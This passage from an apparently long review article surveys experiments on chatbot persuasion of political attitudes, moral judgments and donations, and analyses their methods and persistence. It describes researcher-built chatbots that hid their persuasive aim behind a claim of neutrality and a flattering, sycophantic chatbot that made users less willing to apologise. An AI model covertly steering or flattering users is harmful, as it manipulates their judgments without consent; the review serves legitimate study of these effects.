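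Accounts differ on what participants knew about the chatbot's purpose. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2025), people in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. If so, the effects might be larger when a chatbot hides its aim. But according to the replies to reviewers in the *Peer Review File*, participants were told that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. Participants may have worked out the aim once the model began to argue for one candidate, but the promise of neutrality could easily have made them more trusting. A warning of political bias had reduced the chatbot's effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, so a chatbot that openly worked for a campaign might have a smaller effect than the one in these election experiments. Studies of slanted answers in ordinary chatbot use more directly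 test the effect of a hidden aim.

Vargiu and Nai also object that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. In these experiments, people heard one side for several minutes and then gave their opinion immediately. The US follow-up partly addresses this objection, because the weeks before it fell during a presidential campaign, with advertising from both sides. The effect that remained after those weeks was too small to measure with confidence. Neither study tested what happens when a second chatbot argues the opposite case to the same person, as voters could expect if every campaign used one.

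The election experiments measured only what people said they would do. One referee wanted evidence of real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Lin and colleagues replied that they had told participants about the experiment before the election to avoid influencing its result. This was the responsible choice, but it means nobody knows whether the conversations would have changed any votes.

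## 2023 to 2026: conversations that changed moral judgments

Facts can settle part of an argument about a tax or a candidate, but much less of an argument about whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Researchers put that question to ChatGPT within weeks of its release. They first tested whether one piece of written advice would change people's moral judgments, and later whether longer conversations would. Two teams questioned their participants again after two weeks.

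### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, first asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked several times, in different words and in a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

They then showed these answers to Americans considering the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can switch it to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, someone can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Most people would use the switch but not push the stranger. Each participant read one answer, labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor", and then said whether the sacrifice was right.

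The advice changed judgments in both versions, and it had nearly the same effect under either label. In the bridge version, 63 per cent of people who read ChatGPT's advice to push the stranger thought that pushing was right, compared with 25 per cent of those who read its advice against pushing. Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without any advice, while only 67 per cent thought the other participants' judgments would have been the same without it.

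Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited, because the rest could not correctly identify both the advice and its source afterwards. They had planned this exclusion, but people who remember advice probably also paid more attention to it, so the effect may have been smaller in the full group. They also had no group that judged the dilemma without advice, so we can't tell how much each answer contributed to the difference.

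Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tested ChatGPT's advice on 1,925 people. It influenced them about as much as an expert's advice did, but some decisions did not change, particularly those based on negative emotions.

### Recommendations without reasons

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) examines whether ChatGPT's influence depends on the reasons it gives. The experiment again used the bridge version of the trolley problem, with 1,269 people. When ChatGPT's answer included its argument, 70 per cent of the people it advised to push thought pushing was right, against 27 per cent of those it advised not to. When the answer was only a recommendation, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent. By the time of the experiment, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley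 problem, so the researchers reused its answers from December 2022.

The researchers suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and that any advice offers a way out. People who followed the advice may then have found justifications for it. They rated the advice as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when the same words came from a moral advisor, even though they saw ChatGPT as less of a moral authority.

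*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested the influence of advice on everyday moral problems. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. British participants placed their answers on a 100-point scale between the selfish and the generous option. In the first of three experiments, people who read selfish advice ended about 13 points closer to the selfish option than people who read generous advice. Participants trusted a human philosopher more than ChatGPT, but the philosopher's advice did not influence them more.

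In the second experiment, 490 participants asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with everyday problems before they reached the main question. The researchers had instructed it to be useless to half of them, which gave those participants good reason to distrust it. When one asked how to deal with teammates who were not doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. These participants rated it very poorly, yet its later advice about a moral dilemma changed their answers about as much as it changed the answers of people who had received sensible help. However, the later advice was sensible in both groups, and AdviceAI's ratings recovered considerably after people read it. They may have decided that it was good at ethics despite its poor advice on everyday problems.

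In the third experiment, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants. One group got good reasons, another got absurd reasons, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels, and a third got no reasons, only a summary of the problem they had already read. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the one with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. The published averages imply that the one with good reasons moved people roughly 10 points towards it, which was not significantly more than the one without reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow advice as long as it seems good enough, and that they judge each piece of advice separately. However, good reasons may have had an added effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

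This differs from the conspiracy experiments, in which a model that offered no evidence had little or no effect on the belief. The difference is probably because participants already knew everything relevant about the laptop, so the model had no new facts to give them. When people are torn between two considerations they understand, a recommendation may be enough to decide which one they favor. Judgments that change this easily might also change back, but none of these researchers questioned their participants again later.

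### Process dissociation: two reasons for refusing to do harm

A person who refuses to push the stranger may think that killing is wrong whatever it achieves, or may just care little about the five people on the track. Psychologists separate these motives with *process dissociation*, a method from memory research. Conway and Gawronski (2013) applied it to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*.

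They used ten dilemmas, each in two versions. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes one in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers who will murder them, and a baby is about to cry. Somebody could smother the baby to save the rest. In the second version, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so killing the baby would do more harm than it prevents.

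The method assumes that a person decides in one of three ways. With probability U, she goes by the outcome, accepting the harm when it pays and rejecting it when it does not. If she does not go by the outcome, then with probability D she rejects the harm simply because it is harm. If neither applies, she accepts it. Two equations follow:

P(reject | harm does not pay) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject | harm pays) = (1 − U) × D

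Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

U = P(reject | harm does not pay) − P(reject | harm pays)

D = P(reject | harm pays) ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose a woman rejects harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where it does not lead to a better overall outcome and in five of the ten where it does. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and her D is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83. A man who rejects harm in five of ten dilemmas of each kind has a U of 0 and a D of 0.5. The two would look identical on the traditional dilemmas, in which harm always leads to a better overall outcome.

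U stands for utilitarian, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone, and D stands for deontological, after theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their results. Conway and Gawronski found that they could change each score separately. Giving people a second mental task lowered only U, and encouraging empathy raised only D.

The names still overstate what the scores measure. *Social class and moral judgment* suggests calling them tendencies to maximise outcomes and to reject harm, because a person's answers can be consistent with a principle they do not hold. The scores also depend on few answers. If the woman changed her verdict on two dilemmas, so that she rejected seven of the ten harms that lead to a better overall outcome, her U would fall by half, to 0.2.

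### A rule-based and an outcome-based chatbot

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used process dissociation to measure the effect of much longer conversations. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from outcomes. The comparison has some practical relevance because *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

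Participants first judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, a computer assigned each of them to one of the chatbots. They discussed each dilemma with the chatbot, usually for two or three exchanges, and then judged that dilemma again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 alone again. The table gives the average scores of the 124 people in the analysis. The scores appear to be standardised, which would explain why many are negative.

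| Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, people who talked with the rule-based model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| D, people who talked with the outcome-based model | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| *Gap in D* | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| U, people who talked with the outcome-based model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| U, people who talked with the rule-based model | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
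| *Gap in U* | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles and left the other roughly unchanged. After two weeks, 58 per cent of the gap in D and 82 per cent of the gap in U remained. These shares are larger than those that remained about a month after the political conversations, though the delay was also shorter. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which is fair for U but understates the decay in D.

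They also conclude that utilitarian inclinations stayed stable while deontological ones weakened, but the evidence for this difference is weak. After the conversation, D fell by a significant 0.23 in the rule-based group, and U fell by a nonsignificant 0.16 in the outcome-based group. The two declines are similar, and the researchers did not report a test of whether they differ.

This experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Because participants were randomly assigned, the gap between the groups still shows that the conversations had an effect, but it combines the effects of two models that pushed judgments in different directions. For example, the gap in D narrowed after the conversations ended partly because the outcome-based group's D rose from −0.30 to −0.15. The outcome-based model may have slightly lowered D earlier, or D may drift upward when people see the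 dilemmas for a third time, and a group without a chatbot would have shown which explanation was right.

The researchers excluded 34 of their 160 recruits for not completing all three sessions. If those 34 changed less than the rest, or kept less of their change, the figures in the table are too high.

Participants may have remembered their answers from the second session and repeated them. Lyu and colleagues think a two-week gap is long enough to prevent this, but a story about smothering a baby is easy to remember, especially after arguing about it with a chatbot. The D and U scores are also limited evidence of a change in principles, because the researchers calculated them from verdicts on the same 20 dilemmas the chatbot had argued about. A person could accept the chatbot's view of each case without adopting a principle that she would apply to a new one.

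### Did the effect on moral ratings grow?

Teng and colleagues studied single acts instead of dilemmas. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. The acts included a judge taking a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant, and a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. After rating each act, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot that used a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They spoke aloud and read its replies. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as pets.

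The researchers told the persuading chatbot to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and never to reveal which way it was steering, so the experiment is closer to covert persuasion than most of the political ones. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of any manipulation. This is weak evidence, because someone can notice that a chatbot has an agenda and still like it, and it is unclear what "convincing" means for a conversation about cats.

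| Acts | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row includes only 26 people because the others who returned had not rated any discussed act low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

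Teng and colleagues write that the effect became stronger over the two weeks. Average ratings moved a little further in the chatbot's direction, but this change was not significant in either group. Ratings of the acts from the neutral chats also fell by 0.20 points over the whole period. Measured against those acts, the effect of the arguments for leniency was 0.47 points both on the day of the chat and two weeks later.

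The claim of growth relies mainly on Cohen's d, which the researchers say rose from 1.58 to 2.27 for strictness and from 0.74 to 1.04 for leniency among the same 26 people. (The abstract gives 2.07 instead of 2.27, probably a typo.) These figures do not fit the rest of the results, because with 26 people, a d of 1.58 for a before-and-after change would produce a p-value far smaller than the published 0.001.

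The numbers do fit if the published "d" is the standard deviation of people's changes, which the average change should be divided by to get the effect size. For strictness, the average change just after the chat was 1.25 points, and 1.25 ÷ 1.58 gives a d of 0.79. With 26 people, that produces almost exactly the published p-value. At follow-up, 1.48 ÷ 2.27 gives 0.65, and the p-value matches again. For leniency, d goes from 0.54 to 0.51 among these 26 people, and from 0.61 to 0.64 among all 47. So the standardised effect probably fell somewhat for strictness and hardly changed for leniency. The spread of people's changes grew, as some moved further and others drifted back.

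Regression to the mean is a further problem, because the chatbot steered ratings towards the midpoint of 5. The researchers' overall measure of persuasion makes this worse. For acts the chatbot argued about, they counted any movement in its direction as positive, so a drift from 8 to 7 and another from 2 to 3 both counted as successes. For the neutral-chat acts, they counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so the same two drifts would offset each other. Regression to the mean therefore raises the persuading chatbot's score but largely cancels out of the neutral-chat score.

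In their supplement, Teng and colleagues try to rule out this explanation. They divide the acts in the neutral-chat condition into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, then compare each set with the acts in the persuasion condition that started on the same side. Just after the conversation, ratings had changed only for the acts in the persuasion condition. This is good evidence that the immediate effect was real.

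The researchers' argument that the persuasion lasted is less convincing. They compare the ratings after two weeks with those just after the chat, instead of with the first ratings. Over those two weeks, ratings of the neutral-chat acts that had started above 5 fell significantly, while ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency did not change reliably. The researchers take this stability as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the neutral-chat ratings were falling towards the persuaded ones, and the researchers' own test shows that the gap narrowed significantly (p = 0.033). Among the acts that started below 5, the neutral-chat ratings also rose towards the persuaded ones, though that difference was not significant. Some of the effect may well have survived, but this analysis suggests that it shrank.

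### Chimpanzees and digital humans

A person's concern for a whole class of beings is closer to a value than their judgment of a single act. In an online experiment, researchers asked roughly 400 Americans how bad it would be to harm a chimpanzee or a "digital human", an exact computer simulation of somebody's body and brain. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (as bad as harming an ordinary person). They then had a four-round conversation with GPT-4o, which argued that harming either a chimpanzee or a digital human would be just as wrong as harming a person.

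Average concern for digital humans rose from 44 to 57 points among people who had discussed them. Concern for chimpanzees, which had little room to rise, went from 84 to 88. At the end of the session, the researchers showed participants their earlier answers and invited them to change any that no longer matched their views. The researchers acknowledged that this makes a demand effect very likely. They planned to question the same people again about a month later, but the published results cover only that session.

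The change in concern was at least partly a change in belief. The description stated that digital humans would be able to suffer exactly as people do, but many participants evidently doubted it. On average, participants rated digital humans' capacity for suffering at 54 out of 100 before the conversation and 64 after it. Most of what they wrote to the model was also about whether such beings could suffer. Like the woman who learns something new about hens in cages, a participant could value avoiding suffering as much as before and apply that value to a being that she now thinks can suffer.

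This makes the result easier to understand but less relevant to changes in values. To isolate a change in values, the researchers would have needed to recruit people who already accepted that digital humans can suffer, then test whether the conversation made them care more about that suffering.

### Changed verdicts and changed values

The experiments by Teng and by Lyu allow a partial test of whether values changed, because both teams also asked about things the chatbot had not argued about.

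Teng and colleagues also asked participants how severely each person should be punished. Someone who has come to see nepotism as a serious wrong would normally want a harsher penalty for it. Desired punishment moved slightly in the chatbot's direction just after the conversations, but by the overall measure this effect had disappeared two weeks later. When the two directions were analyzed separately, arguments for leniency had no reliable effect at either time. Arguments for strictness had a reliable effect only at the follow-up, which is hard to explain if the conversation caused it. The researchers reply that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, and that punishment is a separate decision. That may be right, but it would still mean that the chatbot changed one rating of each act while a closely related one stayed mostly unchanged.

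The study's design gives another reason to doubt that the conversations changed people's general moral standards. The same person often became stricter about one act and more lenient about another, depending only on how she had first rated them, and no single standard would produce that pattern. It looks much more like she made eight separate judgments, and the chatbot nudged some of them towards the middle of the scale.

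Lyu and colleagues ran a stronger test in a second experiment with 274 Americans, adding a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based model raised D by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered U by 0.75. The outcome-based model raised U by 0.67 and left D unchanged. Some of the difference could come from reflection, since the control group did not discuss the dilemmas with anyone and *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that reflection alone can push people towards moral rules. But people who talked with the outcome-based model also had to think about their reasons, and their D did not rise, so reflection probably explains little of the difference.

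Afterwards, everyone rated 11 policies as if their local government were considering them. Neither chatbot had been told to discuss these policies, which included free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private guns and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based model reduced support for nearly all of them by raising D. The reductions they count as significant range from about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based model had no such effect on any policy.

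These figures are *indirect effects*, which the researchers calculate by combining the model's effect on D with the association between D and support for a policy. Random assignment justifies a causal reading only of the model's effect on D. People with a high D may oppose legal abortion because of their religion, for instance, and a conversation that raises someone's D for one afternoon need not change their view of abortion. Directly comparing average support in the chatbot and control groups would be more informative, but the article's main results do not include that comparison.

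A change in moral principles also doesn't easily explain the pattern across policies. Someone who becomes more committed to rules against harm might well turn against torture, but it is less clear why she would also turn against legal abortion, gun restrictions and quarantine during an epidemic. Lyu and colleagues point out that all the policies were new. They argue that people who think in terms of rules are wary of taking part in any act that might violate one, so they prefer to leave things as they are.

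A simpler explanation is that D partly measures reluctance to act. In traditional dilemmas, the harmful option always requires action, so people may reject it just because they would rather not get involved, as the review *To kill or not to kill* points out. Process dissociation does not remove this problem, because rejecting the harm means doing nothing in both versions of each dilemma. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a newer method that separates respect for rules from a preference for inaction by adding dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action. If the rule-based chatbot mostly made people more inclined to say no, their D would rise and they would like all 11 proposals less, whatever their subject.

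The lack of any effect from the outcome-based model is easier to interpret. The researchers had predicted it because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy will do. That argument works for gun control but less well for compulsory organ donation after death, which would save lives without harming the donor's health. A person who had come to care more about total welfare should like that policy better, yet the estimated effect was 0.02 points (−0.18 to 0.24).

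People may care more about the consequences of a verdict when they are judging themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version readily took the participant's side, and the other did not. People who had talked with the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. This change in judgment carried over to their intentions, as they said they were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues measured both just after the chat. They had no group that didn't chat, so the flattering version may have hardened people's views, or the other version may have softened them. Either way, people can change their verdict on one conflict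 without changing their views about when apologies are due.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, took the most direct approach and measured values themselves, using a standard questionnaire that asks people how much they resemble someone who wants, say, success or the welfare of others. In a single session, 200 Americans wrote advice on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. They filled in a different part of the questionnaire after each dilemma. Before writing about the second, three quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help participants think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary.

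After the discussion, people gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from higher scores for values such as achievement and power. The size is notable because nobody had asked the models to persuade. But the discussions took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think could have contributed.

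By the end of the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The whole session took about half an hour. Rahman and colleagues interpret the shift as a temporary change in which values were on people's minds, not in their underlying priorities. If they are right, that is a reason for caution about the other experiments, because even a questionnaire designed to measure lasting values can pick up a change that fades within minutes. Changes in reported values can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, without a chatbot, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. But such exercises openly target particular values, for example by asking people to think of reasons why a value matters.

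## Mid-2026: AI against expert persuaders, and how much lasted

Most of the earlier experiments compared a persuasive chatbot with an unrelated chat or a written message, so they could not show whether a skilled person would have done just as well in the same few minutes. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published experiments in which AI models competed with human persuaders, including championship debaters and professional fundraisers. In September they questioned the participants again, up to ten months after the conversations, and added the results to a revised version of the paper in November. Earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion took place at most about two months after the conversations.

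### Debaters, tournament winners and fundraisers

The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 online volunteers. In the first three, a computer matched each participant with an AI model that argued for one of ten British policy proposals, a human who did the same, or a control chatbot that discussed something neutral. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They instructed the models, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, to use facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 policy study.

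The human persuaders came from four groups:

- random laypeople from the same online platform as the participants
- selected laypeople, who had won a four-round persuasion tournament
- elite debaters with experience of world championships, who chose their issues, researched them in advance and practised on real participants for about an hour and a half
- professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers (the median) and received the issues a week ahead

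The experts competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour.

The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than random laypeople did, 5.6 points further than selected laypeople and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. (The lead over the debaters was 6.0 points when the researchers compared them only with AI conversations from the same experiment.) The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI models moved them 5.9 points further than that (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 7.5). Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person, depending on the group.

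The humans' choice of approach does not seem to explain why they lost. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more or less persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts.

The format probably put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders could not start typing while they waited for a reply. Debaters and canvassers are also used to speaking, and canvassers can usually see how the other person reacts. The results therefore apply to typed conversations between strangers. A friend or a doctor might still be more persuasive than an AI.

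### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

For the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI, compared with 6.0 points in the first experiment. The debaters also had more experience by then, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

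The same experiment included an AI that had to write like a human. Normally the models replied in under a second, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers made the slower AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its length was harder to control because models follow word limits only loosely, so they set a new target each day:

next target = (debaters' average − p × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − p)

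Here p is the share of the planned conversations the model has finished. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the model has averaged 60 halfway through. Its next target is (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. If it averages 42 from then on, it will finish with an average of 51. In practice the models averaged 55.

At human speed and length, the AI lost its lead. It finished 4.2 points behind the unrestricted AI, level with the coached debaters.

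Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the unrestricted one made about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied.

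This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the restriction changed both speed and length, and participants also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood. Their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much, which suggests that information mattered more than warmth.

### Pennies for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023, so the cause suited them. Claude was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

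Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6) and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0). More people donated after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the intentions and unsigned petitions of earlier studies, but the stakes were very low. The firm's real donors had given an average of about £36 of their own money, rather than part of a bonus that a researcher had just given them.

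### The September 2026 follow-up

The researchers invited everyone back in September 2026. The median delay was 10 months for the first two experiments, 5 months for the third and 4.5 months for the donation experiment. Of the participants in the first three experiments, 2,782 (at most about 69 per cent) rated the same policies again.

| Persuader, first three experiments | Immediate effect, in points | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) | Share retained |
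|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| *AI's lead* | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

Both columns of effects come from the same conversations. The AI's effect was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect was not. Return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers checked for selective dropout.

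The 14 per cent share is imprecise. Dividing the ends of the interval by 12.9 gives a range of 3 to 26 per cent, even before allowing for uncertainty about the immediate effect. The same calculation for the human persuaders gives a range from below zero to 26 per cent. Human persuasion may therefore last as well as AI persuasion, and the AI may have stayed ahead only because its immediate effect was larger.

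Hackenburg and colleagues had a reason to expect AI persuasion to fade faster than human persuasion. Psychologists have found that attitudes tend to last longer when people think carefully about the arguments, and a rapid stream of long messages leaves little time for that. The follow-up shows no sign of this, though the estimate for human persuaders is too uncertain for a strong test.

The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but they reused the statistical models they had registered for the immediate effects, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable analysis.

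Participants from the donation experiment received a new £1 and decided again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0). Even at the upper end of that range, about two thirds of the lead had disappeared. Forgetting may not explain all of the decline, because people who gave in the spring may feel they have already done their share.

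### Persistence in one table

The table puts this follow-up beside the earlier ones, in order of delay. Where researchers calculated the share in two ways, it gives both.

| Experiment and subject | Delay | People who answered again | Share retained | Basis of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, moral dilemmas | 2 weeks | 124 | 58% (rejecting harm), 82% (judging by outcomes) | Gap between two chatbots' groups |
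| Teng and colleagues, moral ratings | 2 weeks | 47 | About 100% for leniency, probably too high | Comparison with acts from neutral chats |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, policy | 1 month | People from the GPT-4o conversations | 36% and 42% | Treated against control |
| Rabb and colleagues, antisemitic conspiracy theories | 35–44 days | 896 | 49% or 80% | Individual changes, or treated group's average |
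| Lin and colleagues, US election | 41 days on average | 1,936 | 34% or 26% | Individual changes, or gap between groups |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conspiracy theories | 2 months | 529 | About 100% | Change since the conversation |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, policy | 5–10 months | 2,782 | 14% | Treated against control |

The figures for Costello, Pennycook and Rand are from 2024. When they corrected the study's data in September 2026, they kept the original restrictions on which follow-up answers to analyse.

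### Why some changes last longer

Differences in the method of calculation explain part of the spread, and differences in the length of the delay probably explain more. Dropout is too small to explain the gap between the original conspiracy study and the US election study. Beliefs about facts may last longer than attitudes, or political attitudes may fade because people keep hearing the other side, but these two explanations are harder to tell apart.

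The calculation matters most where researchers used individual changes, because that method also counts changes that the chatbot did not cause. Ignoring the adjustment for starting ratings, the result is roughly

share retained = (T × t + O × o) ÷ (T + O)

where T is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the changes that the chatbot caused, O is the variance of all other changes, and t and o are the shares of each that last.

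Suppose two chatbots push everyone 1.5 points in opposite directions, so T is 2.25. Ratings also change for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so O is 25. If none of the persuasion lasts but 37 per cent of the other changes do, the formula gives 9.25 ÷ 27.25, or 34 per cent. This equals the published figure for the US election, even though no persuasion lasted in this invented case. The real case is probably less extreme, because a chatbot moves some people much more than others, which makes T larger.

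In the election study, the two methods gave very different results for people's intention to vote for Trump. Measured by individual changes, 63 per cent of the effect lasted. Measured by direct comparison, the groups differed by 2.2 percentage points just after the conversation and by 0.04 points at follow-up. The later estimate is so uncertain (−2.55 to 2.64) that the whole effect could have lasted, but 63 per cent is not a reliable estimate. In their commentary, Vargiu and Nai cited the third of the effect on candidate preference that lasted as evidence against the criticism that the shifts were volatile, but the direct comparison gives them much less support.

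Dropout matters less. Even if everyone who missed the two-month survey had gone back to their old belief, about two thirds of the effect in the original conspiracy study would remain. That is well above the 34 per cent that remained in the election study.

The two British policy studies give the best evidence on how long the effect lasts. They used similar issues, the same kind of rating scale and a control group, and they shared several researchers. About 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month and 14 per cent after five to ten months. If 60 per cent of what was left disappeared every month, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. Most of the loss therefore probably comes early, and a smaller part of the change fades slowly, perhaps because a minority of people keep their new view. The models and persuasion instructions differed between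 the studies, so time may not explain the whole drop.

Belief in conspiracy theories stayed almost level for two months, whereas most of the effect on policy attitudes had gone after one, so time alone can't explain the difference. Conspiracy theories make claims about facts, and a person who has learned that a piece of evidence was wrong has little reason to believe it again. The fairest comparison is between the antisemitic conspiracy theories and the US election, because both teams used individual changes and waited about six weeks. The shares that lasted were 49 per cent (45 to 53) and 34 per cent (23 to 44). This fits with changes in beliefs about facts lasting longer, but the gap is much smaller than the original conspiracy study would suggest. The comparison is also imperfect because the election chatbots had a much smaller immediate effect, so unrelated changes could influence the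 result more.

Other evidence counts against a simple rule that facts make a change last. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) tested a fact-check of the claim that immigration from the European Union was harming Britain's National Health Service. The 1,841 participants corrected their beliefs, but the effect had gone by the follow-up. The fact-checks of the 2020 US campaign lost about half of their effect in a week. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, changes in moral judgments mostly lasted for two weeks, though no new fact was at issue. Rabb and colleagues measured both beliefs and attitudes in one experiment, and the shares of the effects that lasted were almost the same (49 and 53 per cent), though only a small group contributed to the attitude figure.

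The amount of evidence, and the time people spend with it, may matter more than whether the subject is factual. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports an experiment, run without a chatbot, in which Republicans worked at length through a large body of accurate, politically balanced evidence just before the 2024 election. Their trust in elections rose by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations compared with a control group that studied general political information, and the paper describes the change as durable. But a lot of information is evidently not enough by itself, since the AI models in the expert study made about 37 claims per conversation and most of their effect still faded.

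Later opposing messages could also explain this pattern, even if facts and attitudes don't differ in how well changes last. A voter who warms to Harris in September will see weeks of advertisements against her, while few people try to win back someone who has stopped believing the moon landings were faked. Lin and colleagues looked for this effect by asking participants how closely they had followed news about the candidates, but found no clear evidence that it affected how much of the change in candidate preference lasted.

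This result is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate implies that the share retained would be about 0.3 lower among people who followed the news extremely closely than among people who ignored it. That difference could be due to chance, but it is nearly as large as the overall share retained, 0.34. Among Harris supporters, however, the effect on their stated likelihood of voting lasted slightly better when they followed the news closely. News may weaken a change that the other side attacks and reinforce one that a person's own side repeats.

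Persuasion can also last after people encounter opposition. In the Miami canvassing experiment, the gap between treated and control voters remained after they saw an attack advertisement. None of the chatbot follow-ups tested this. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have the same chatbot argue about a factual belief with some people and about a policy with others, later show a random half of each group the opposing case, and question everyone after the same delay.

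## Late 2026: influence in ordinary chatbot use

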